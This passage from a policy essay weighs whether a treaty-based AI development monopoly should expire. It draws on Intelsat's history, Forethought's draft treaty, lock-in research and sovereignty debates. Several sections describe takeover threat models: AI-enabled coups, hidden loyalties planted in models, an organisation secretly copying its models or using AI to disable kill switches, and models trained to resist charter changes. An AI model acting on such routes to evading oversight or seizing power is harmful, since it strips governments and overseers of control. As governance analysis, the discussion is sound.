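During the first 15 years, excluding the other nine developers prevents an annual risk of about 1.8%, but after the risk falls, it prevents only about 0.09%. A monopoly that itself added an annual risk of 0.5% would therefore be well worth having in the early period but not afterwards.

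The founders would not know in advance when the risk would fall, and might not recognise the fall when it happened. Finke suggests a council of experts, which could estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the limits on AI. Governments might reject the council's estimate because they were more or less cautious than the experts, or cared more about unemployment than about rogue AI.

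They could easily end the monopoly too early or too late. Suppose again that the monopoly adds 0.5% a year. Ending it ten years early is then worse than ending it ten years late. If the risk falls only after year 25, opening the field in year 15 instead of waiting raises the chance of catastrophe over the 50 years by about 10 percentage points. If the risk falls after year 15, keeping the monopoly until year 25 raises the chance by only 3 or 4 points, but keeping it for the full 50 years raises it by nearly 12. This is a reason to err on the side of waiting, but not to wait forever.

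## The case for a time limit: error, lock-in and unchecked power

The comparison of closing early with closing late assumed that the danger from the monopoly itself stays at 0.5% a year and that its members could close it whenever they chose. People who want a time limit doubt both. They expect the founders to make mistakes in designing the institution and fear that advanced AI would make those mistakes, and any abuse of power, much harder to correct.

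### Designing for a world nobody has seen

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue for provisional arrangements in *AGI and World Government*, a Forethought note of January 2026. They consider how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. If alignment works, someone must have the final say when the AI's written rules are unclear, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control systems that might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival. The board would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination, and other governments would get power back only if it chose to return it.

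MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that the founders should adopt a time-limited structure and bind themselves to renegotiate it after a set number of years. Designing a good government for such a world is very hard, and they think people will do it much better after more thought and with help from AGI and superintelligence.

MacAskill and Hadshar show how easily a sensible voting rule could fail. If each person had one vote, a country could gain power by multiplying its population, since AGI might make it possible to create digital citizens or to raise children with artificial wombs and robots. If each country had one vote, around 100 smaller countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore prefer fixed shares weighted by country, but they admit that these could eventually become very disproportionate too.

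They hold these views weakly. They claim only that the prospect of an accidental world government makes an interim arrangement more attractive, not that such an arrangement is the best choice overall.

A time limit may come too late to prevent unchecked power. MacAskill's draft treaty allows renegotiation five years after AGI, but by then the board may already be too powerful to challenge. Under the draft, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and amendments would need two-thirds, so nobody could change the terms without American consent. Members would also be consulting the organisation's own AI on whether to curb the organisation, with no independent system of similar ability to check its answer. An earlier deadline would preserve more of the members' bargaining power, but they would have learned less by then.

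### Intelsat's interim arrangement

MacAskill and Hadshar use Intelsat, the satellite consortium, as their precedent. In the early 1960s the United States trailed the Soviet Union in the space race but led in communications satellites, and it could have built a global system alone. Instead, in 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build one with other countries.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the bargain that followed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. All sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans wanted to settle the permanent terms later, when they would be stronger. The United States agreed because it wanted a quick deal and control over the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. It also tried to make the interim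 period last as long as possible.

The 1964 terms, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the American member, COMSAT, 61% of the votes. Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. Later members could hold at most 17% between them, so COMSAT's share could never fall below about 50.6%. COMSAT also managed the system and could outvote everyone else on routine matters. But fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets and large contracts, needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points together, so COMSAT needed some European support for these decisions.

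A committee of the members had to recommend definitive arrangements by January 1969, and the members hoped to have them in force a year later. The committee had to consider making the interim arrangements permanent. Under Article XV, the interim arrangements would stay in force until definitive ones replaced them, so a failed negotiation would have left COMSAT in charge.

The talks took three conferences. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and delegates agreed on a text in May 1971. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, sixty days after two-thirds of the interim members had joined. Those members also had to account for two-thirds of the investment shares, so the United States could have blocked it.

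The United States made large concessions in the new agreement, which capped its share of the votes at 40%, however much it used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. The agreement also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, and a procedure that let members set up separate regional systems, which the interim terms had ruled out.

This is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes keep a promise to share power, but much weaker evidence that a temporary monopoly will end, because the renegotiation mainly changed who controlled Intelsat. The definitive agreement still referred to a single global system, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional satellites in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s eventually eroded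 that monopoly, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. An exclusive AI developer would not face such competition, because its treaty would prohibit it.

The United States also had reasons to make concessions that might not apply to AI. It expected its lead in satellites to shrink, whereas a lead in AI could grow if AI systems did much of the research. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to make the same trade if its dominance grows over time.

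Intelsat could not use its satellites to overpower its members. Armed forces had their own classified systems, and Intelsat depended on ground stations that other countries had to build or allow. Members of an AI organisation might have similar leverage at first, since nobody can yet replace the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines or Taiwan's TSMC's chips. But they could lose it once the organisation had enough chips. Intelsat is therefore a useful model for founding an AI organisation, and perhaps for renegotiating its terms while members can still withhold something it needs, but it offers little guidance on bargaining with a body that already has superintelligence.

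### Power without an outside rival

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened only when new leaders became unwilling to continue as before. In his view, economic failure does not explain why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last longer, since Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their people starved. He thinks the new leaders changed course mainly because they could see richer and freer countries abroad. A regime could shut out such comparisons, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually become easy to conquer. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, since there would be no other country to compare it with or to overtake it.

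Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one is left. He admits that these figures involve much guesswork. The evidence is also limited, because the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that he counts it as basically one case.

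An AI monopoly would leave many countries in existence, so the 25% does not apply to it directly, but whoever controlled the monopoly could use its AI to dominate other countries. When Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI might let one country or bloc subjugate the rest, Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. That reply would not hold for an exclusive developer, which would be set up to keep its breakthroughs to itself, with secure laboratories and a ban on other developers.

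*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could seize power from inside an AI project or a government. Today even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI systems could replace many of these people, and someone might make the systems loyal to one leader in ways that others could not easily detect. A few senior officials might also have exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in weapons development, persuasion and hacking.

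Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share frontier systems with several stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Members of a monopoly could follow the first recommendation but not the second, at least for frontier models. A loyalty hidden in the only developer's models could reach every government that used them.

A time limit would do little to prevent a coup in the monopoly's first few years. If the danger is greatest when AI first surpasses people at planning and hacking, a fifteen-year monopoly might carry almost as much risk of a coup as a permanent one. Independent audits and divided control of the model weights would help more, because they would apply from the start. A time limit would work better against slower abuses, such as growing secrecy or favours for the largest shareholder, which other members might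 notice but lack the votes to stop.

Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity would otherwise be doomed. That could justify a monopoly during an emergency, but its supporters would then have to show that the emergency was continuing.

### How AI could make institutions last

Lock-in occurs when institutions or values become practically impossible to change. Human institutions have rarely come close to it, because their founders die, later officials reinterpret the rules, and the people who enforce those rules may lose faith in them.

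Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove these causes of change. An institution could train an AI to understand its aims in detail and store it as a digital file. It would keep copies in many places and compare them regularly, so that it could repair any damaged copy from the others. AI systems would also carry out the institution's work. If a question arose that the founders had not foreseen, the institution could restart an original copy and ask how the aims applied, whereas a human institution would have to rely on a successor's interpretation. The originals could also test whether newer systems still had the same aims.

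The institution would still need enough power to defeat any rebellion or outside attack. The three researchers think that with such power it could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They are describing what would be technically possible and assume that people can align AI reliably. If the institution's alignment methods failed, it might preserve aims that nobody had chosen.

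The idea is still speculative. Holden Karnofsky used it in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his account "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but no institution of this kind exists to test it on.

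An exclusive developer could become powerful enough for lock-in more easily than most institutions, because other countries would have agreed not to compete with it. But ending its exclusive right would not necessarily undo the lock-in. If engineers had built AI systems to defend the founding members' voting shares, those systems might keep defending them after the treaty expired. The founders would therefore also need to limit what the organisation could make permanent during its term, for example by forbidding it from building systems that resist changes to its charter.

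### The ordinary costs of monopoly

Even a well-behaved monopoly could charge more than competing firms could, and it would have less reason to improve its products, particularly when a new product would mainly replace one it already sold. Intelsat had to lower its prices when competition arrived in rich countries. Its rules required it to charge all customers the same prices, so poorer countries paid less as well, even where it had no competitors.

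Small losses in growth compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a monopoly on frontier AI cut the world's economic growth from 3% to 2% a year. The world economy would be about 14% smaller after 15 years than it would have been without the monopoly, and about 62% smaller after a century.

Supporters of a monopoly can answer that slower progress is the goal. This is a good answer while researchers use each extra year to make dangerous systems safer. It does not justify delaying useful, low-risk work, and it weakens as researchers solve the safety problems.

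A monopoly could also slow safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress, and they suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They accept that this would involve trade-offs in security and control.

### What happens at the expiry date

A time limit would postpone the decision about permanence until members knew more. By the fifteenth year, they would have seen how the organisation behaved and whether its safety methods worked. They would still have to choose between renewing the monopoly and reopening the field, and might be unable to reverse either choice.

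If the organisation published its models' weights, nobody could recall them. If it only let the ban lapse, companies and armed forces would start new projects, and members would have to shut these down to restore the monopoly. Competition could also produce lock-in if one developer got far enough ahead to dominate the rest. A monopoly under a single company or government would then have replaced one under shared control.

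At every expiry date, members could argue that renewal is safer because they can always reopen the field later. If they renewed each time for this reason, the monopoly would be permanent in practice. If the organisation also became harder to challenge during each term, members might eventually be unable to refuse renewal. They could reduce both risks by raising the compute threshold in steps, which would give them some evidence about competition before they committed to it.

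### Reform from within

Defenders of a permanent body reply that its members could reform it without needing an expiry date. The members could replace its directors, change the voting shares, split it into competing laboratories or end its exclusive right. They could also act when the evidence justified it, instead of on a date guessed years earlier.

Intelsat supports this reply as well. Its members turned it from a treaty organisation into a business by amending the definitive agreement, although no expiry clause forced them to. The amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* refers to "the Company" that now has the satellites, and to a "Lifeline Connectivity Obligation" to continue serving certain customers.

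But Intelsat's members were responding to competition from cables and other satellites, and Caplan's communist reformers had seen how people lived in other countries. In both cases, insiders carried out the reform largely because of what was happening outside. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and an AI monopoly's member governments could still see misconduct and complain about it. But they would find it harder to tell whether the organisation was needlessly slow or had chosen the wrong approach to safety, because nobody else would be doing comparable work.

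If a permanent body had a workable amendment procedure, the main remaining difference between it and a temporary one would be what happened when members disagreed. Deadlock would keep a permanent monopoly going but end a temporary one, assuming that someone could hold the organisation to its term. This matters most when one member has a veto, as the United States did in Intelsat's early years and would under MacAskill's draft. That member could block reform of a permanent monopoly alone, but it would need other members' support to renew a temporary one, provided that the founders had required more than a simple majority for renewal.

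## Whether a transitional monopoly would actually end

An expiry date is useful only if someone can hold the organisation to it. Members of an ordinary treaty organisation can stop paying, leave, or build an alternative. An organisation with superintelligence might be able to ignore the loss of money and members, and prevent anyone from building an alternative.

### From AI project to world government

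In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar describe how a project's governing board could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it has the final say over what the project's AI obeys and AGI leads quickly to superintelligence. The board's control would extend to later systems because the first AGI would help build them.

Whether a lead is decisive depends on what others have. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine a project that could quickly raise its own army, outmanoeuvre other governments without using force, or claim the resources of space before anyone else.

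The board could return power by publishing its models or giving the weights to political leaders, but nobody could make it do either unless other governments stepped in quickly. A treaty deadline would end the monopoly only if the board chose to honour it.

An international monopoly would be especially hard to check from outside. If a private company held a monopoly, its own government could take it over by force. Foreign governments could threaten a single country's project with war, or withhold chipmaking equipment until they got access to the model weights. A consortium that included the strongest countries and the whole chip supply chain would be much less vulnerable to such pressure.

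MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a consortium, and use a very simple model to show how its members could restrain one another. If each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, and four leaders would have to agree, the chance that all four want to is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. The calculation is correct only if the leaders' wishes are independent. That may be roughly right for tyranny, but it is much less plausible for prolonging a monopoly. All the founding governments would share the monopoly's profits and influence, so if one were persuaded to keep it, the others would probably be persuaded by the same argument.

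The board might give up power voluntarily. The United States, after all, did not use its atomic monopoly to conquer the world, though it may not have been able to. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantages (KatjaGrace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one reader thought a few bombs, quickly replenished, might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and army, and most of its factories, to Germany.

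According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks that human powers also hold back from attacking because people dislike staking everything on an even chance of doubling it, a caution that AI systems may lack. A board of human governors would presumably keep some of this caution. But the board could stay on past its term without attacking anyone, by carrying on as before and leaving its members to decide whether to risk a confrontation.

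### Speed, scale and concentration

The danger depends on how fast AI improves, how long rapid improvement lasts, and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar say nobody yet knows any of these, but that the evidence does not rule out progress that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in KatjaGrace's discussion, thought speed and surprise mattered most. He thought that a firm that came to dominate the economy gradually was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. He saw the danger in a sudden change in which resources were valuable. If AI research abruptly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. An international project would be less likely to surprise its own members, provided their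 inspectors could see its latest results.

If progress is slower, the project will still need other people's chips, electricity and engineers for years. Its members could withhold these if it refused to give up its exclusive right, so an expiry clause would work much as it does in other treaties.

However, slower progress would not end the monopoly by itself, because a treaty monopoly would outlaw much of the copying that helped erode earlier technological leads. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay introducing a RAND report of the same name, recounts how Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded as the technology spread, competitors copied it and further gains became harder.

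RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) also finds that a lead can grow without self-improving AI. A leader that deploys its systems widely collects data to improve them, and it can spend its profits on infrastructure that rivals cannot match. In the report's simulations, modest early leads either faded or, once these feedbacks were strong enough, compounded into extreme dominance. The follower got much better returns from acting while the gap was still small.

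These simulations model competing economies, and they don't establish how strong the feedbacks will be in practice. An exclusive developer would still benefit from both feedbacks, and the law would keep competitors out. Its members would therefore have to use the extra time from slower progress, because a lead that was still manageable in year five might not be in year fifteen.

### Why a clause may not be enough

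When the term ended, the treaty would allow members to train large models again. To do so, they would need chips, data centres and people who knew how to build frontier systems. If the organisation or its largest member resisted, the others would also need a way to enforce the deadline. MacAskill's draft treaty counts enforcing the organisation's agreements as a major decision, like amending the treaty, so the American veto would cover enforcement against the United States itself.

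Intelsat's early members were in a better position. Any of them could leave on three months' notice under the interim terms that the UK Foreign Office published. When bids were equally good, the organisation tried to spread contracts among member countries in rough proportion to their investment. Members had free access to inventions and technical data, according to Forethought's history of Intelsat, so their engineers could learn the technology while the American company ran the system.

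An AI developer could not safely be that open. In a later comment on that history, Forethought suggests sharing only some kinds of information and giving members encrypted pieces of the weights. These precautions would make theft harder but would also leave members with less of the knowledge needed to compete once the monopoly ended.

Founders would therefore have to prepare early for the monopoly's end. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, similarly advises the leaders of a US government project to plan from the start how they would use a decisive advantage without resorting to violence, taking away other countries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse admits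 that this may be impossible, in which case the project should put diplomacy first.

Under the same proposal, the project would need approval from a board of technical experts before it trained new models or gave existing ones more authority. An international organisation could similarly be required to get its member governments' approval for each more capable generation of models. The governments could then refuse approval until the organisation had agreed to the terms of its ending. The rule would be much less useful if the governments giving approval were also those that gained most from the monopoly.

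### Split weights, shut-off switches and neutral AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which contains MacAskill's draft, proposes technical safeguards as well, mainly to stop the United States from taking over the project after AGI arrives. These safeguards also affect whether members could end the monopoly.

If it proves technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights so that only two-thirds of the founding members, acting together, could unlock them. Forethought names Shamir's secret sharing as a suitable method. With nine founders, six would have to agree. The project would hide the decryption key, s, in a polynomial with five random coefficients:

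f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder would receive one point on this curve. Any six points determine the whole curve and so reveal s. Five points fit every possible value of s equally well, so five founders who pooled their points would learn nothing about the key. (Real systems do this with whole numbers modulo a large prime.)

No country could then unlock a stored model alone, and any four founders could make the model unusable by destroying their points, provided no other copy existed. That would help if members wanted to retire the organisation's models at the end of its term. But the project has to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controls the data centre might be able to copy it then, unless the chips prevent this. Four founders could also stop the others from releasing the weights, so outside developers would have to start without them even after the ban lapsed.

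The founders' leaders would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. MacAskill concedes that the Americans might refuse. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version in which each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy only its own. If the United States owned half, the other eight founders could destroy at most half of the project's computing power, leaving the rest with the country they were trying to restrain.

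Kill switches would give members a strong threat while the organisation was new. The threat would weaken once members' hospitals, banks and armed forces depended on the organisation's models, because a shutdown would hurt members too. The threat would fail if the organisation had secretly copied its models to other data centres or used its AI to disable the switches.

The draft treaty also allows members to restrict what the AI is aligned to, for example by ensuring that it is not loyal to any single country or person. If this worked, a president could not simply order the models to seize the organisation. But models loyal to the board as a whole might still help it stay in power after the board's term ends. The founders would need a further rule that the models must not help enforce the exclusive right after it expires.

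Such a rule would be only as secure as the procedure for changing it. Under the draft, a two-thirds majority sets the constraints on the AI's constitution, so the same majority could presumably remove this rule just before the deadline. If engineers instead trained the models to resist any change to the rule, nobody could correct a mistake in it, and the founders would have created the kind of lock-in that the time limit was supposed to prevent.

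These safeguards can block the organisation's actions, but none would give anyone else the ability to build frontier AI. For that, members would need to keep some laboratories of their own working below the compute threshold.

### Who would control the deadline

MacAskill's draft doesn't say what happens if a deadline is missed, so negotiators would have to add a default rule. Exclusivity could either continue until members voted to end it or lapse unless they voted to renew it. Suppose either vote counted as a major decision, like amending the treaty, and so needed two-thirds of the votes. Votes are allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% is reserved for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% is for sale.

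If exclusivity continued by default, the United States could preserve it alone, since all the other members together would have only 48%. If it lapsed by default, the United States could end it alone by refusing to renew it. To renew it, the United States would need nearly 15 more percentage points. The other founders together could barely supply these, bringing the total to 67%, but if they held equal shares, all eight would have to agree.

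Making the monopoly lapse by default therefore makes permanence less likely, but it gives the United States a different source of bargaining power. American companies would probably do best in open competition, so the United States could threaten to let the monopoly lapse unless the other members accepted worse terms.

The result changes if companies buy the 23%, because they can own equity but cannot vote. If their shares were excluded from the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or about 67.5%, and could end or prolong exclusivity alone under either default. Its share would fall below two-thirds if countries bought more than one of the 23 points. But because the project would sell this equity in stages, the United States could hold the same 67.5% at the beginning if unsold shares were also excluded.

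The article's summary of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. Under that rule, the United States would need the support of five other founders, however many votes it had. The appended treaty text omits this safeguard.

| Rule for major decisions | If exclusivity continues unless ended | If exclusivity lapses unless renewed |
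|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes, with the US holding 52% | The US alone can keep it | The US alone can end it |
| Two-thirds of votes, with the US holding 67.5% | The US alone can keep or end it | The US alone can keep or end it |
| Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | The US, or any four founders, can keep it | The US, or any four founders, can end it |

Requiring the founders' agreement would protect smaller founders from American control, but it would also make decisions harder to pass, so the default would be more likely to take effect. Founders who add this requirement should choose the default especially carefully.

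### An institution or an intention

A monopoly is transitional as an institution, and not just in its founders' intentions, only if its exclusive right expires without a vote and others can then build frontier AI. Both conditions must hold before the organisation gains a decisive strategic advantage.

MacAskill's draft treaty expresses an intention to end the monopoly but does not require it to end. It has no default, gives the United States a veto, and sets a deadline that may come too late. If AI progress turned out to be slow, members might still have enough leverage to negotiate an end.

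Founders could do better by tying the deadline to an earlier event, such as AI taking over most AI research, and by forbidding the organisation to train stronger models until its members agree on what comes next. They could also keep experienced teams working in several countries, with enough chips to expand when the ban ends.

This would make the monopoly less secure while it lasted, because the teams best prepared to compete after it ended would also be best able to cheat before then. Governments that find this too dangerous should expect the monopoly to become permanent and decide whether to join on that basis.

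## Sovereignty objections, and whether a time limit answers them

A government that joined an exclusive developer would promise not to build the most capable AI on its own territory with its own money. Many governments would refuse on grounds of sovereignty, which could mean at least four different objections. The first is that a treaty cannot bind a state that has not agreed to it. The second is that a country that cannot build a decisive technology depends on the countries that can. The third is that some members would have far more control over the organisation than others. The fourth is that a world authority may be dangerous or illegitimate even if its members share power fairly. A time limit helps with some of these objections much more than with others.

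### Consent

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. According to the commentary *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a later convention on the treaties of international organisations has a very similar rule, so an AI organisation could not bind non-consenting states by signing treaties itself.

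India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they broke no promise under it when they built nuclear weapons. A country that stayed out of an AI monopoly would likewise not be bound by its ban on large training runs. Members could refuse to sell that country chips, since this would restrict only their own companies. They would find it much harder to justify the sabotage or military strikes that MIRI's proposed agreement allows, because they would have to claim self-defence or win approval from the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto it.

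The United States government has been the bluntest about refusing consent. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he dismissed joint international efforts as either symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination". In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was open to working with other countries on particular security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Both men spoke before the heads of the big American laboratories called for a slower pace in September, but the White House accord that followed was a voluntary arrangement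 with American companies and fell far short of accepting an international authority.

Supporters of a monopoly reply that states already pool their sovereignty. Members of the European Union obey some laws that their own ministers voted against, because they agreed in advance to majority voting. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, similarly distinguishes a constraint a state endorses by signing a treaty from one outsiders force on it. This largely answers the objection for states that join willingly.

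Consent is less convincing if a country signs only because it would otherwise lose its supply of chips. Pettit, a philosopher who works on political freedom, counts attaching a penalty to an option as interference. A powerful body may not have to make the threat. Ronzoni (2024), in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, points out that weaker parties often anticipate what a stronger one might do and adjust their behaviour.

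Founders could try to make joining more attractive instead. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) blames the failure of the Baruch Plan on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even for humanity's benefit. It recommends building trust first, through outside audits and shared technical standards, and funding useful AI applications so that every signatory has a stake in the agreement. These recommendations are sensible, but ControlAI also calls the surrender of power in arms control "largely symbolic", which understates what governments would lose. Stalin already had a bomb programme under way when the Americans asked him to give it up, and the United States would now have to shut down frontier work at some of its most valuable companies.

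### Dependence on whoever builds the models

Most countries have no frontier AI industry to give up, so their governments worry more about relying on someone else's. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes this worry for "bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government helped write the paper.

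They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and China had 231,000. The other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them, less than a thirteenth of the American total.

Abecassis and colleagues think this leaves the bridge powers with a choice between "dependency" and "weakness". If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier could copy sensitive data, hold back its best models, raise its prices or cut off service. Its values would also shape everything customers built on its models. If the bridge powers limit their use of these systems to avoid these risks, they may fall behind economically and militarily.

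Building a national AI champion would cost too much for nearly all countries. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost over $20 billion. They warn that their method has serious limitations, and cite other forecasts that are much higher. They also doubt that open models, whose weights anyone can download, solve the problem, because licences may forbid military uses and governments may stop companies from releasing the most capable models.

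They therefore propose that the bridge powers pool their resources and build frontier models together. The European Union planned five large computing centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each, and the partnership could coordinate these with other members' machines. It could also recruit from abroad. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 either come from countries other than the United States and China or work in one. (That figure flatters the bridge powers, since it includes people who left them long ago for American companies.)

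The bridge powers' partnership would be a third developer, after the Americans and Chinese, and the proposal would not forbid anyone else from competing. The bridge powers could hardly enforce such a ban against two countries with so many more chips, and they don't need one. Abecassis and colleagues write that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence". A model somewhat behind the best would still give members something to fall back on if a foreign supplier cut them off, which would make the threat of a cutoff less useful. It would also strengthen their position in negotiations over international rules.

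An exclusive developer would remove that fallback. Members would exchange several foreign suppliers for one that they partly controlled, and the value of this would depend on how much control they got. Abecassis and colleagues do offer one argument for any multinational project, including a monopoly. A single government has few internal reasons to share its technology, but members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold it.

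The partnership also has weaknesses. It would still need chips from American companies, as its proposers admit, so it would replace some of its members' dependence on foreign models with dependence on foreign hardware. It would do little for a country such as Ethiopia, which has too little computing power to contribute much. It would also add another frontier developer to the race that a monopoly is supposed to stop.

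Supporters of a monopoly can also argue that the race itself reduces these countries' control. Brazil has no vote at OpenAI or DeepSeek, and it would have no say if one of them caused a catastrophe. Under a treaty, it might at least have a right to use the models and a seat on the council. This reply is strong for countries with no prospect of building frontier AI, which would give up very little. It is weaker for France, Japan or South Korea, which might build something useful together.

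Kratsios gave the American government's answer to dependence at the Delhi summit. He said that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any country, and urged governments to buy American technology and run it on infrastructure they own while their own companies catch up. Ownership would protect a country's data and make a sudden cut-off less damaging, but the country would still need someone else to supply the next generation of chips, and probably of models.

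### Unequal control

China's government has complained repeatedly about unequal control of AI. In June, a foreign ministry spokesperson said AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). In July, another spokesperson opposed technological blockades in AI (Sputnik, *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI*, 2026).

That month 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) described it as part of a push to shape technology governance outside the United Nations. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He told the conference that AI could not be "governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies",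 according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The opinion piece *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO* (Khalid, 2026), published in a Pakistani newspaper, welcomed the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a claim to digital sovereignty by poorer countries. The blog post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), citing the Chinese foreign ministry, reports that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had ratified its agreement. WAICO's announced work is cooperation and training, which makes it closer to a development agency than to an exclusive AI developer. President Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.

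These statements are not a Chinese position on an AI monopoly, which nobody has formally proposed to China. They also serve China's interests, since it already has 15% of the world's computing capacity and faces American restrictions on chip exports. Still, they suggest which terms Beijing would reject. If members of a Western-led monopoly denied chips to outsiders, China would surely call it a blockade. It might also suspect that talk of safety was meant to protect an American lead. When the laboratory chiefs called for a slowdown in September, the foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering" and asked for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

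Forethought openly defends unequal control. Its draft treaty would give the United States a majority of the votes, and in its note on world government, it prefers a coalition of democracies to a body that represents everyone. One reason is that the United States would probably proceed alone rather than accept a global democracy. Another is that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding rule by one person. Moving from one person to a hundred million multiplies the number represented by 10^8, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

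The arithmetic treats representation as a way to collect a range of moral views. Someone in Nigeria or Vietnam could accept every number and still object that other people's governments would be making the decisions. On Pettit's view, only states that represent their people can claim a right not to be dominated from outside, so Brazil's complaint would have more moral weight than China's. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges this view. But whatever the moral weight of China's complaint, the founders would need its cooperation far more than Brazil's.

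Forethought proposes offering the countries its plan excludes major benefits from AGI and credible reassurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. It sees this as a matter of safety as well as fairness, because governments that feared an accidental world government might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project's data centres. The benefits are easier to deliver, because the organisation can start providing them at once. A guarantee of sovereignty is hardest to believe once the organisation is strong enough to break it, which is also when countries most need it.

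### A world authority

Immanuel Kant gave the classic warning against a world state in his 1795 essay on perpetual peace. He preferred separate states to a single power that had absorbed the rest, even though he believed that separate states live in a condition of war unless a federation restrains them. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that the result is a "soulless despotism" that finally collapses into anarchy. He wanted peace to rest on a balance between vigorous competitors.

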